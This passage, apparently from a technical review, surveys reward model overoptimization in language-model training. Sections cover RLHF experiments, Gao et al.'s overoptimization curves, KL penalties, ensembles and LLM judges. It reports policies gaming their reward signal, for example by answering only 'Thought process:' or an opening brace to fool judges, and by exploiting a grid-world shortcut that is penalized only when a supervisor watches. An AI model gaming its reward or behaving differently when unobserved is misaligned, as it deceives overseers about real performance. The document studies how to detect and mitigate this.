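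R-AIRL updates the discriminator three times for every policy update. The discriminator trains for 250 steps before the policy starts to learn, and later draws its examples from a replay buffer of the 50 most recent batches. R-AIRL also clips extreme rewards.

Fanconi and colleagues didn't compare three discriminator updates with one, so we can't tell from their results how much the extra updates helped. GAD appeared stable with one update. The number needed probably depends on how far the policy moves between discriminator updates, and therefore on the policy's learning rate.

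Clipping made little difference. Without it, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. With various clipping limits, it solved between 52% and 58%.

The choice of labels mattered far more. If every expert solution is labeled positive and every policy solution negative, the discriminator can separate them by style without learning anything about reasoning. More updates would not fix this, because the labels teach the discriminator to recognize who wrote a solution. R-AIRL instead labels a policy solution positive when its final answer matches the expert's. In a test with another 3-billion-parameter model, this change raised accuracy on GSM8K from 31% to 56%.

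Fanconi and colleagues describe R-AIRL as needing no external verifier, but comparing final answers with the expert's is close to what a verifier does when the expert's answer is correct. GAD's discriminator lacks this source of information because two good chat answers rarely match word for word.

### Scoring the last token or every token

R-AIRL's discriminator can score a solution only at its last token (sparse), at every fifteenth token (interval), or at every token (dense). Dense scores could in principle show the policy where its reasoning went wrong, but in training they were often less reliable. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved on the first attempt.

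| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert solutions | 70.1 | 66.6 | 76.6 |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.8 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.8 | 67.6 | 87.8 |
| R-AIRL, dense | 38.4 | 64.6 | 89.6 |
| Reward from checking the answer | 89.0 | 83.3 | 91.6 |

Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on three datasets, and sparse rewards were the best of the three approaches in seven of the nine cases. The dense result of 38.4% is especially poor given that they saved the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy in each run.

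They attribute the instability to errors in the token scores, more of which reach the policy when rewards are dense. A dense reward also averages over the whole solution, so a policy could raise it by writing many plausible-looking steps, whether or not they lead to the right answer.

In some runs, the learned reward rose while accuracy on new problems did not. The discriminator's accuracy was also an unreliable measure of progress, because it approaches 50% both when the policy writes solutions as good as the expert's and when the policy has learned to exploit the discriminator's mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues could distinguish these cases only by checking the policy's answers on held-out problems.

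The dense discriminator behind the 38.4% result still contained useful information. Sampling 16 solutions per problem from the policy with that result and keeping the one the discriminator scored highest raised accuracy to 55.7%. Choosing among 16 samples optimizes the score much less than hundreds of training steps do.

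## Frozen reward models trained on human preferences

The amount of optimization that makes a learned score unreliable is easiest to measure when the score is fixed. Developers of chat models usually freeze the reward model before they train the policy. Any output that the frozen model overrates then keeps its high score for the whole run, as happened with long answers under GAD's frozen discriminator.

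### Games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward predictor learned from these choices while the agent trained.

To test which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues replaced the contractors with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. One variant collected all its comparisons at the start of training, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, and performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same moves. They explain that an agent encounters different situations as it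 learns, so a predictor trained only on early play captured only part of the true reward.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave the reward model much more relevant data before freezing it. Their agents learned nine games from expert demonstrations and 6,800 comparisons, collected over 50 million steps. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent from scratch against it.

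No new agent did significantly better than the original ones, even though this reward model had learned from the whole history of a successful agent, which should have made the new agents' task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and their actual scores collapsed while the predicted reward rose dramatically.

The clips in the 6,800 comparisons used to train the reward model contain at most 340,000 steps, under 1% of the original run, and all come from one agent as it learned to play well. An agent that starts again can learn by a different route, which the training data may not cover. The reward model was also imprecise about when rewards occurred. Its totals over 1,000 steps matched the true reward better than its totals over 25 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues say this imprecision made some games exploitable.

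When labeling continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw performance drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose. They found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback.

### Summaries that people liked less as their scores rose

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports the same failure with text and human judges. The policy summarized Reddit posts in under 48 tokens. Labelers compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned from their choices, and PPO trained the policy against the reward model with a KL penalty.

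"Learning to summarize from human feedback" describes an experiment to test how far a policy could be optimized against a reward model. A series of policies were trained against an early version of the reward model with different KL penalties, and labelers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the predictions became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. The paper includes samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 and describes them as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though they still reflect the rough gist of the post.

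The early reward model learned from about 47,000 comparisons. Only about 2,600 of them included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy was trained against an even earlier reward model. The heavily optimized summaries were therefore unlike almost everything in the early reward model's training data.

A score computed by a formula can also fail in this way. Stiennon and colleagues also optimized summaries for ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

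Lower accuracy on a trained policy's outputs does not by itself show that the policy has exploited the reward model. The final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers on 70% of pairs from the policy before reinforcement learning and 62% of pairs from the policy after it. But the labelers' agreement with each other also fell, from 71% to 60%. The later pairs were harder to judge, and the reward model still agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with each other.

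### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Measuring this decline precisely takes a very large number of human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality of a response.

They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score of its responses.

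They compared best-of-n sampling, which here keeps the response with the highest proxy score, with reinforcement learning by PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. In both cases they measured how far the policy had moved by

d = √KL(π, π_init)

where π_init is the policy before optimization. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 samples give about 5.9 and 60,000 give about 10.

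The average gold score followed a simple curve for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b × log d)

The coefficient a describes the initial gain in quality, and b describes how quickly further optimization erodes it. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples and then tested it with up to 60,000. It still fitted, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

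These curves average over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. The table shows the answers that a small proxy with 12 million parameters selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Samples | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
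| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward model gave the correct answer, "sponge," a mediocre score, and optimizing against the proxy replaced that answer with "tornado." The gold model is also fallible, because it scored "pothole" above "sponge."

### Where the curves peak

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

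d = a/(2b), with a gold score of a²/(4b)

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b × log d, so the peak is at

d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gold score of b × e^(a/b − 1)

The best-of-n curve returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance of its peak and four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is about 2.7 times the distance of its peak and 7.4 times the KL divergence.

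Gao, Schulman and Hilton plot their coefficients but don't print the values, so the example below uses made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
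| 15 | 225 | out of reach | 0.88 |
| 20.1 | 403 | out of reach | 0 |

Best-of-n reaches its peak here with about 148 samples but would need about 24 million to lose the whole gain, so the amount of sampling required gives some protection. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because a policy can pass the peak just by training for longer. In the experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew steadily. The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score has started to fall, so it can't show when the policy has passed the peak.

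The peak for reinforcement learning is also very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.2 to 0.18 raises the best KL divergence from 55 to 106 and the peak score from 1.48 to 1.86. A developer who estimates b slightly wrong could stop training far too early or far too late.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while the coefficient b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies gave about the same initial benefit but withstood more optimization.

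More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton checked whether the small datasets had given the models too few updates. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The repeated passes did not improve the gold score either. The problem was therefore a lack of data, which is one of the toy discriminator's three faults.

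The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, didn't exploit the proxy more than the smaller one. It started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow these curves.

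### What later work confirmed and revised

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. The reinforcement learning curve, d(a − b × log d), fit the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

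Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule for how the amount of data affects the highest gold score a proxy can reach. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy's highest gold score grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

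√(log M) grows slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from 2.53 to 3.55. If the rule held that far, another gain of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

The data are not enough to determine the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), with R² of 0.990 against 0.992. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better. All the faster-growing formulas fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting a fixed pool of responses, so nobody has yet checked the rule on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

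They also derive a limit on the possible gain. In their model each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part holds even for a perfect reward model. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in this model, reveal nothing about the rest. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

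In the proof, the proxy scores every response at its expected true reward, so a response that no comparison covered gets an average score. Further optimization against this proxy can stop improving the policy, but it can't make the policy worse. The declines in the experiments therefore require a reward model that scores some responses higher than the evidence justifies.

### Unfamiliar outputs and biased data

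A policy that starts writing very long answers may be exploiting either of two faults in the reward model. The reward model may score ordinary answers accurately but give wrong scores to answers longer than any in its training data. Or it may overrate length even among ordinary answers, because the labelers did or because the longer answers in its training data happened to be more informative.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the decline in their experiments to unfamiliar outputs. They first consider whether random errors could explain it. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a rise of one point in the proxy score goes with an average rise in the gold score of

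Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, a one-point gain in proxy score corresponds to a 0.8-point gain in gold score. Noise of this kind makes progress slower than it looks, but it can't make the gold score fall. A fall must come from something that goes wrong as the policy's outputs change, and the most natural explanation is that the proxy extrapolates poorly.

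Small edits can reveal a reward model's bias on ordinary outputs. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve existing summaries with such edits, then asked other people and the reward model to choose between the two versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Their appendix gives slightly different figures, 76.2% and 66.0%. It also shows almost no gap for edits that made the summary longer, which people preferred 88.6% of the time and the reward model 89.2%. Lightly edited summaries are ordinary outputs, so the reward model was biased against shortening edits before any policy trained against it.

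Stiennon and colleagues tested a smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, by adding the question "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice. The model preferred the version with the pointless question about two times in three. It probably learned this from the many other posts in the dataset that do ask for advice.

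Collecting new labels during training can show whether a reward model fails because it lacks data or because its labels are faulty. In the Atari experiments, the loopholes closed when a program supplied correct labels throughout training, so the frozen reward models had lacked data. Some problems remained when a person kept supplying labels, because the labels themselves were faulty and more from the same person would have taught the same mistakes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

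A developer can apply this test by asking the original labelers to judge a sample of the policy's highest-scoring outputs. If the labelers dislike those outputs, the reward model has made an error that their labels can correct. If they like the outputs but a more careful check shows that the outputs are poor, the labels are wrong. This second case can't arise in the gold-reward experiments, because the gold score is correct by definition.

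Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective. This changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but overoptimization continued and may have become worse. They also found that smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length.

### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

Developers use a KL penalty mainly to keep the policy away from outputs unfamiliar to the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues add that it encourages the policy to vary its outputs.

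Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested KL penalties of different strengths. At a given KL divergence, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably change the gold score. The policy only stopped earlier on the same gold-score curve, so they compare the penalty's effect to early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

If the result holds generally, a penalty helps only when the developer sets it so that training stops near the peak. Finding the peak requires a trusted measure of quality, such as regular human evaluation. Higuchi and colleagues reach a compatible theoretical conclusion for a simplified reward that depends on one hidden direction in the data. Weakening the penalty increases the policy's reward but also magnifies the reward model's errors, so only a certain range of penalties works well.

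A KL penalty offers little protection against biases such as a preference for length, because a policy can lengthen its answers somewhat without moving far from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final policy with a penalty, and its summaries of news articles averaged 175 characters, compared with 127 for the supervised model of the same size. Part of the extra length was useful, since labelers also rated these summaries higher, but the penalty applies to useful length and padding alike.

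Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors cause a more extreme failure. Suppose that typical errors in the reward are around 1, and that the chance of an error larger than t falls only as 1/t². An error above one million then has a probability of one in a trillion under the reference model. A policy that produces such outputs once in a thousand responses raises its average reward by about 1,000. Its KL divergence is only about 0.02, because 99.9% of its responses are unchanged. If rewards were normally distributed, a policy with the same divergence could gain at most 0.2 standard deviations, according to the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived.

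Training is unlikely to find such a policy, because sampling would almost never produce an output that rare. For reward models with light-tailed errors, like the two that Kwa and colleagues tested, the ordinary biases are more pressing.

### Combining several reward models

Another common defense is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Each model starts from different random weights or is trained on a different sample of the data, so the models should give different scores to unfamiliar outputs. The policy can train on the average score or, more cautiously, on the lowest.

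Suppose three reward models all give a good answer a score of 1. The table shows how each might score a worthless answer.

| Scores for the worthless answer | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |

If one of the three models makes a small error, averaging their scores is enough to rank the good answer first. If the error is large, only taking the lowest score works. Neither method works if all three models share an error.

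Reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors, because they usually learn from the same labelers and often start from the same pretrained network. If the labelers prefer long answers, every model will learn to score long answers higher. The models can also extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their scores will then agree closely on outputs that none of them has learned to judge.

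Two papers from 2023 tested reward model ensembles. Coste, Anwar and colleagues found that ensembles help reduce overoptimization (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*). Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" (*Helping or Herding?*). Aouad and colleagues cite both papers among the methods that can reduce the harm.

Disagreement within an ensemble can also show which outputs need labels. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors per task and asked people to label the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the method because it did no better than random choice and slowed updates to the reward model.

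### Updating the reward model during training

Collecting new labels for the policy's current outputs directly addresses the lack of data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit by dividing a run of total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. According to their formula, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k. In the earlier example, four rounds would add about 2.05 to the peak score of 1.48. They didn't test this estimate, and it is probably optimistic because it assumes that each new reward model scores the improved policy's outputs as accurately as the first one scored the original's.

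The updates need information from outside the reward model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) includes a comparison method that trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring response in each group to the lowest-scoring one, without any person or program checking which is better. If the top response is an exploit, this update raises its score further. PRIME, a 2025 method that the same paper uses as a baseline, alternates between training the policy and training a process reward model, which scores the steps of an answer as well as its result. Alternating keeps the reward model's training data up to date, but the quality of the labels still limits the quality of the new scores.

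*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to label new outputs without asking people again. The policy is itself a judge that writes a critique of two responses and then chooses the better one. Because there are only two options, it can choose correctly for bad reasons. In several leading models, 20% to 30% of the correct choices came with flawed critiques.

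Wang and colleagues rewarded the policy for critiques that made the same main points as a human critique. Few datasets include human critiques, so they trained a second network, MetaRM, to predict this reward for the remaining examples. MetaRM becomes less accurate as the policy's critiques change during training, so they kept updating it. Fresh labels came from the examples with a human critique, where a language model can compare any new critique with the human one. They report that the policy did about as well as one trained with human critiques for every example.

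To limit the reward that MetaRM's mistakes could produce, they also gave no reward for a wrong choice, however good its critique, when labels for the choice itself were available. Scoring critiques by the share of the human's points that they covered tended to cause reward hacking, presumably because a critique can cover more points by listing everything. They therefore used a similarity measure that also penalizes extra points.

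Updating the reward model during training doesn't guarantee stability. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that the performance of earlier online methods collapses after some number of batches. Its own method, which updates the reward model and the policy in turn, avoids this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. Since this change to the policy's update was enough to prevent the collapse, errors in the reward model may not have been the main cause.

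Freezing the reward model is sometimes safer than updating it. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) ran experiments on seven tasks in which the observed reward contains a loophole, such as a faulty sensor that adds a bonus. They trained a reward model on early data without the loophole, using numerical rewards instead of human preferences. They then froze it while the policy continued to train, because further updates on the observed rewards would have taught it to reward the loophole.

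In five of the seven tasks, the policy did as well on average as one trained on the true reward. The clearest failure came in a small grid world where a shortcut is always forbidden but penalized only when a supervisor is present. The reward model had trained only with the supervisor present, and its predictions were wrong when the supervisor was absent. Nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward.

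One of the five apparent successes, training a four-legged robot to run forward, included a severe failure. In one of ten runs, the policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model. Its predicted reward rose far above anything the robot could achieve, while its actual performance collapsed. The average over the ten runs hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the failure.

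## A language-model judge that rewarded empty answers

Training a reward model takes thousands of labeled comparisons. Many developers skip that step and prompt a general-purpose language model to judge the policy's answers. This looks easy when a question has a known answer, because the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and only has to reply yes or no.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a run in which this setup failed completely in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 reasoning questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Accepted answers earned a reward of 1 and rejected answers 0. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

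Afterwards, the policy answered 94% of 5,000 new questions with "Thought process:" and nothing more. Most of its other answers were similar openers, such as a statement that it would solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these empty answers correct.

The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this because its coefficient was only 0.01. Suppose the starting model had a one-in-a-million chance of giving such an answer. A policy that always gave one would have a KL divergence of about 14, for a penalty of 0.14. With 90% of its answers accepted, its reward after the penalty would be 0.76, which is more than it would earn from real attempts unless the judge accepted over three-quarters of them.

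### Whether the judge was underfit

The judge had learned from far more text than the small discriminator in the Stanford code experiment, but probably very little of it trained the judge to reject empty answers. Wrong answers are usually attempts, such as a full solution with a mistake, and people rarely submit just an opening line. *CompassVerifier* (2025) similarly reports that general-purpose models often overlook truncated or repetitive answers.

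The judge was reliable on ordinary answers. Its agreement with human graders had a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But it then gave high scores to a kind of output it had rarely or never learned to grade, much as the Stanford discriminator apparently did with text that was not code.

The analogy has weaknesses, though. The gap in the judge's training data is inferred, because Zhao and colleagues could not inspect that data. Their standard prompt also told judges to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so the judge had an instruction that covered this case.

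The strongest evidence against the analogy is that changing the prompt fixed much of the problem without any training. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt, the judge's false positive rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. The judge could evidently distinguish an empty answer from a correct one, but it usually failed to when the prompt included the question. On a set of open-ended questions, the same change lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so missing training data may still explain part of the failure.

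### False-positive rates of different judges

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten answers with no content, using questions from five datasets. A false positive means the judge accepted one of these answers. The last column gives the highest false positive rate for any one answer on any one dataset.

| Judge | Type | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
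| Llama3-70B | General, open | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General, open | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General, open | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | General, proprietary | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | General, proprietary | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | General, proprietary | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Omni-Judge | Trained to judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| General-Verifier | Trained to judge | 9.7% | 87.0% |
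| Multi-sub RM | Trained to judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |

The proprietary models did much better than the large open ones, but their rates varied widely with the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.7% on a set of questions from many subjects and 28.2% on competition mathematics. o1 averaged 0.4% on the competition problems and 17.6% on school mathematics.

For training, the highest acceptance rate for any one empty answer can matter more than the average, because a policy needs only one answer that the judge will reward. General-Verifier rejected most of the empty answers almost every time, but it accepted one of them on 87% of the competition problems.

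### Larger judges and majority voting

Larger judges were often more vulnerable. Among the Qwen2.5 models, false positives were common at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, less common at 7 to 14 billion, and common again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model, at 0.5 billion, had the lowest rate, but its verdicts barely agreed with those of human graders (a kappa of 0.10).

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the policy's answer. They had noticed Claude 4 Sonnet doing this occasionally. This explanation would account for why removing the question helped so much. If it is right, false positives should also be more common on questions the judge can solve. Qwen2.5-72B fits this pattern, with false positive rates of 87.6% on school mathematics and 54.0% on competition problems, as do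 GPT-4o and o1. Claude 4 Sonnet shows the opposite pattern.

The effect of size also depends on the test. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tried 13 kinds of worthless answer on mathematics problems and found that larger judges generally accepted fewer of them. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% on average, compared with 66.8% in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The two studies used different worthless answers and different prompts. For judges without special training, Huang and colleagues left the question out of the prompt and told the judge to reject nonsense.

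Majority voting did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step before each verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. The average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Because they introduced the reasoning and the voting together, the results don't show which caused the rise.

Majority voting can only correct mistakes that a judge makes less than half the time. If a judge accepts an empty answer with probability 0.3, a majority vote over five independent verdicts accepts it with probability 0.16. If the judge accepts it with probability 0.9, the vote accepts it with probability 0.99.

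### Adding truncated answers to the training data

To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues trained judges on examples of empty answers. They started with the 160,000 examples used to train Multi-sub RM, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution and kept only its first sentence. In a typical one, GPT-4o-mini wrote that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of some donations. They labeled all these sentences as wrong, added them to the original examples, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data.

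The 7-billion-parameter version, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and 2.9% at worst, although none of the test answers appeared in the added data. It still agreed closely with human graders (kappa 0.90), so it had not just become stricter with all answers. The 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8% on average, with a kappa of 0.87.

The added negatives explain only a small part of this success. Multi-sub RM started from the same model as Master-RM-7B and used the same prompt, but trained without the truncated answers. Its false-positive rate was already 1.1%. The rate was at most 0.1% on the three mathematics datasets, which left almost no room for improvement there. The clearest gain was on the open-ended questions, where the rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

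The verdicts in the original 160,000 examples came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same judge that had accepted openers as correct answers in the collapsed run. Its verdicts were still useful, presumably because most of the responses it graded were ordinary attempts, which it judges well.

It is unclear how far the repair generalizes. The test answers are more generic than the added sentences, and some are only punctuation, but none contains a final answer. A judge could reject them all just by learning to reject responses without a final answer. That rule would not help with a response that confidently asserts a wrong answer.

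A missing answer can be harder to detect when the response has more content. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested another trained reward model on responses that made no final choice, though they could include a long analysis and even mention the correct answer. The model accepted 11.5% of them.

Zhao and colleagues also didn't train a policy against Master-RM. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi point out that the repair has only been tested offline. A policy in training might find other answers that the repaired judge overrates, as a new adversarial search did with another retrained judge in their review.

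### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also make a judge more vulnerable. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers that a rule-based program had rejected. This raised its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62.

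The judge then supplied the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter policy. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply and diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers, and performance later collapsed. Most of the answers that exploited the judge were a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. In a similar run, the policy did not exploit the original, less accurate model.

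A policy trained with xVerify, a judge that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, did not learn to exploit it. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. Huang and colleagues suggest that a worthless answer can mislead a judge's written reasoning, and that training on verdicts alone teaches a judge to ignore irrelevant features. Leaving out the reasoning isn't enough, because the Qwen2.5-72B judge in Zhao and colleagues' tests also gave one-word verdicts and was still fooled.

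### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A judge's false-positive rate doesn't show whether a policy will ever produce the answers that it wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two factors in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Here N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow a given worthless pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of times per step that training rewards the pattern. If a step has 256 responses, 4% of them follow the pattern, and the judge accepts 30% of those, the exposure is about 3.

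Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 14 worthless patterns. The policy produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses on its own, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data that contained them in different amounts. In the main experiments, the policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became common within the 300 training steps.

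The results also help explain why Huang and colleagues' more accurate, fine-tuned judge was easier to exploit. It accepted an opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard problems, the same starting policies learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

The policy exploited judges only on hard problems. When few honest answers succeed, an accepted exploit scores well above its group's average, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. Each accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

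The openers in the original collapse may have had high exposure because many ordinary solutions begin with them, and the policy only had to stop writing early. Chance also affects whether a run collapses. In Gupta and Joshi's experiment with a yes-or-no judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty outputs.

A judge's mistakes can also do little harm. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy trained on a language-model judge's scores reached a true score of 0.865, almost the same as the 0.871 average with an exact checker. The paper concludes that policies exploit a judge when it overrates behavior they can reach.

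Newer judges accept fewer empty answers. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially one of the 14 patterns. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one pattern on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4%, and no others. But their prompt left out the question, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Fluent answers that fool a judge

A judge that rejects empty answers can still accept wrong answers that look like real work. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics with judges that had no reference answers. A 3-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 57% of a policy's test answers to accepting 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The exploits were fluent solutions with mistakes. One correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

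Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool in Wang's experiments. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied judges that grade answers against lists of criteria, also found that a stronger judge reduced exploitation but did not end it.

An exploit can also earn high scores from the judge that a developer uses as a check. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, whose scores served as the gold reward. When the judges gave a score directly, the training reward rose while the gold reward fell, which is the usual sign of overoptimization. When they reasoned before scoring, both rewards rose.

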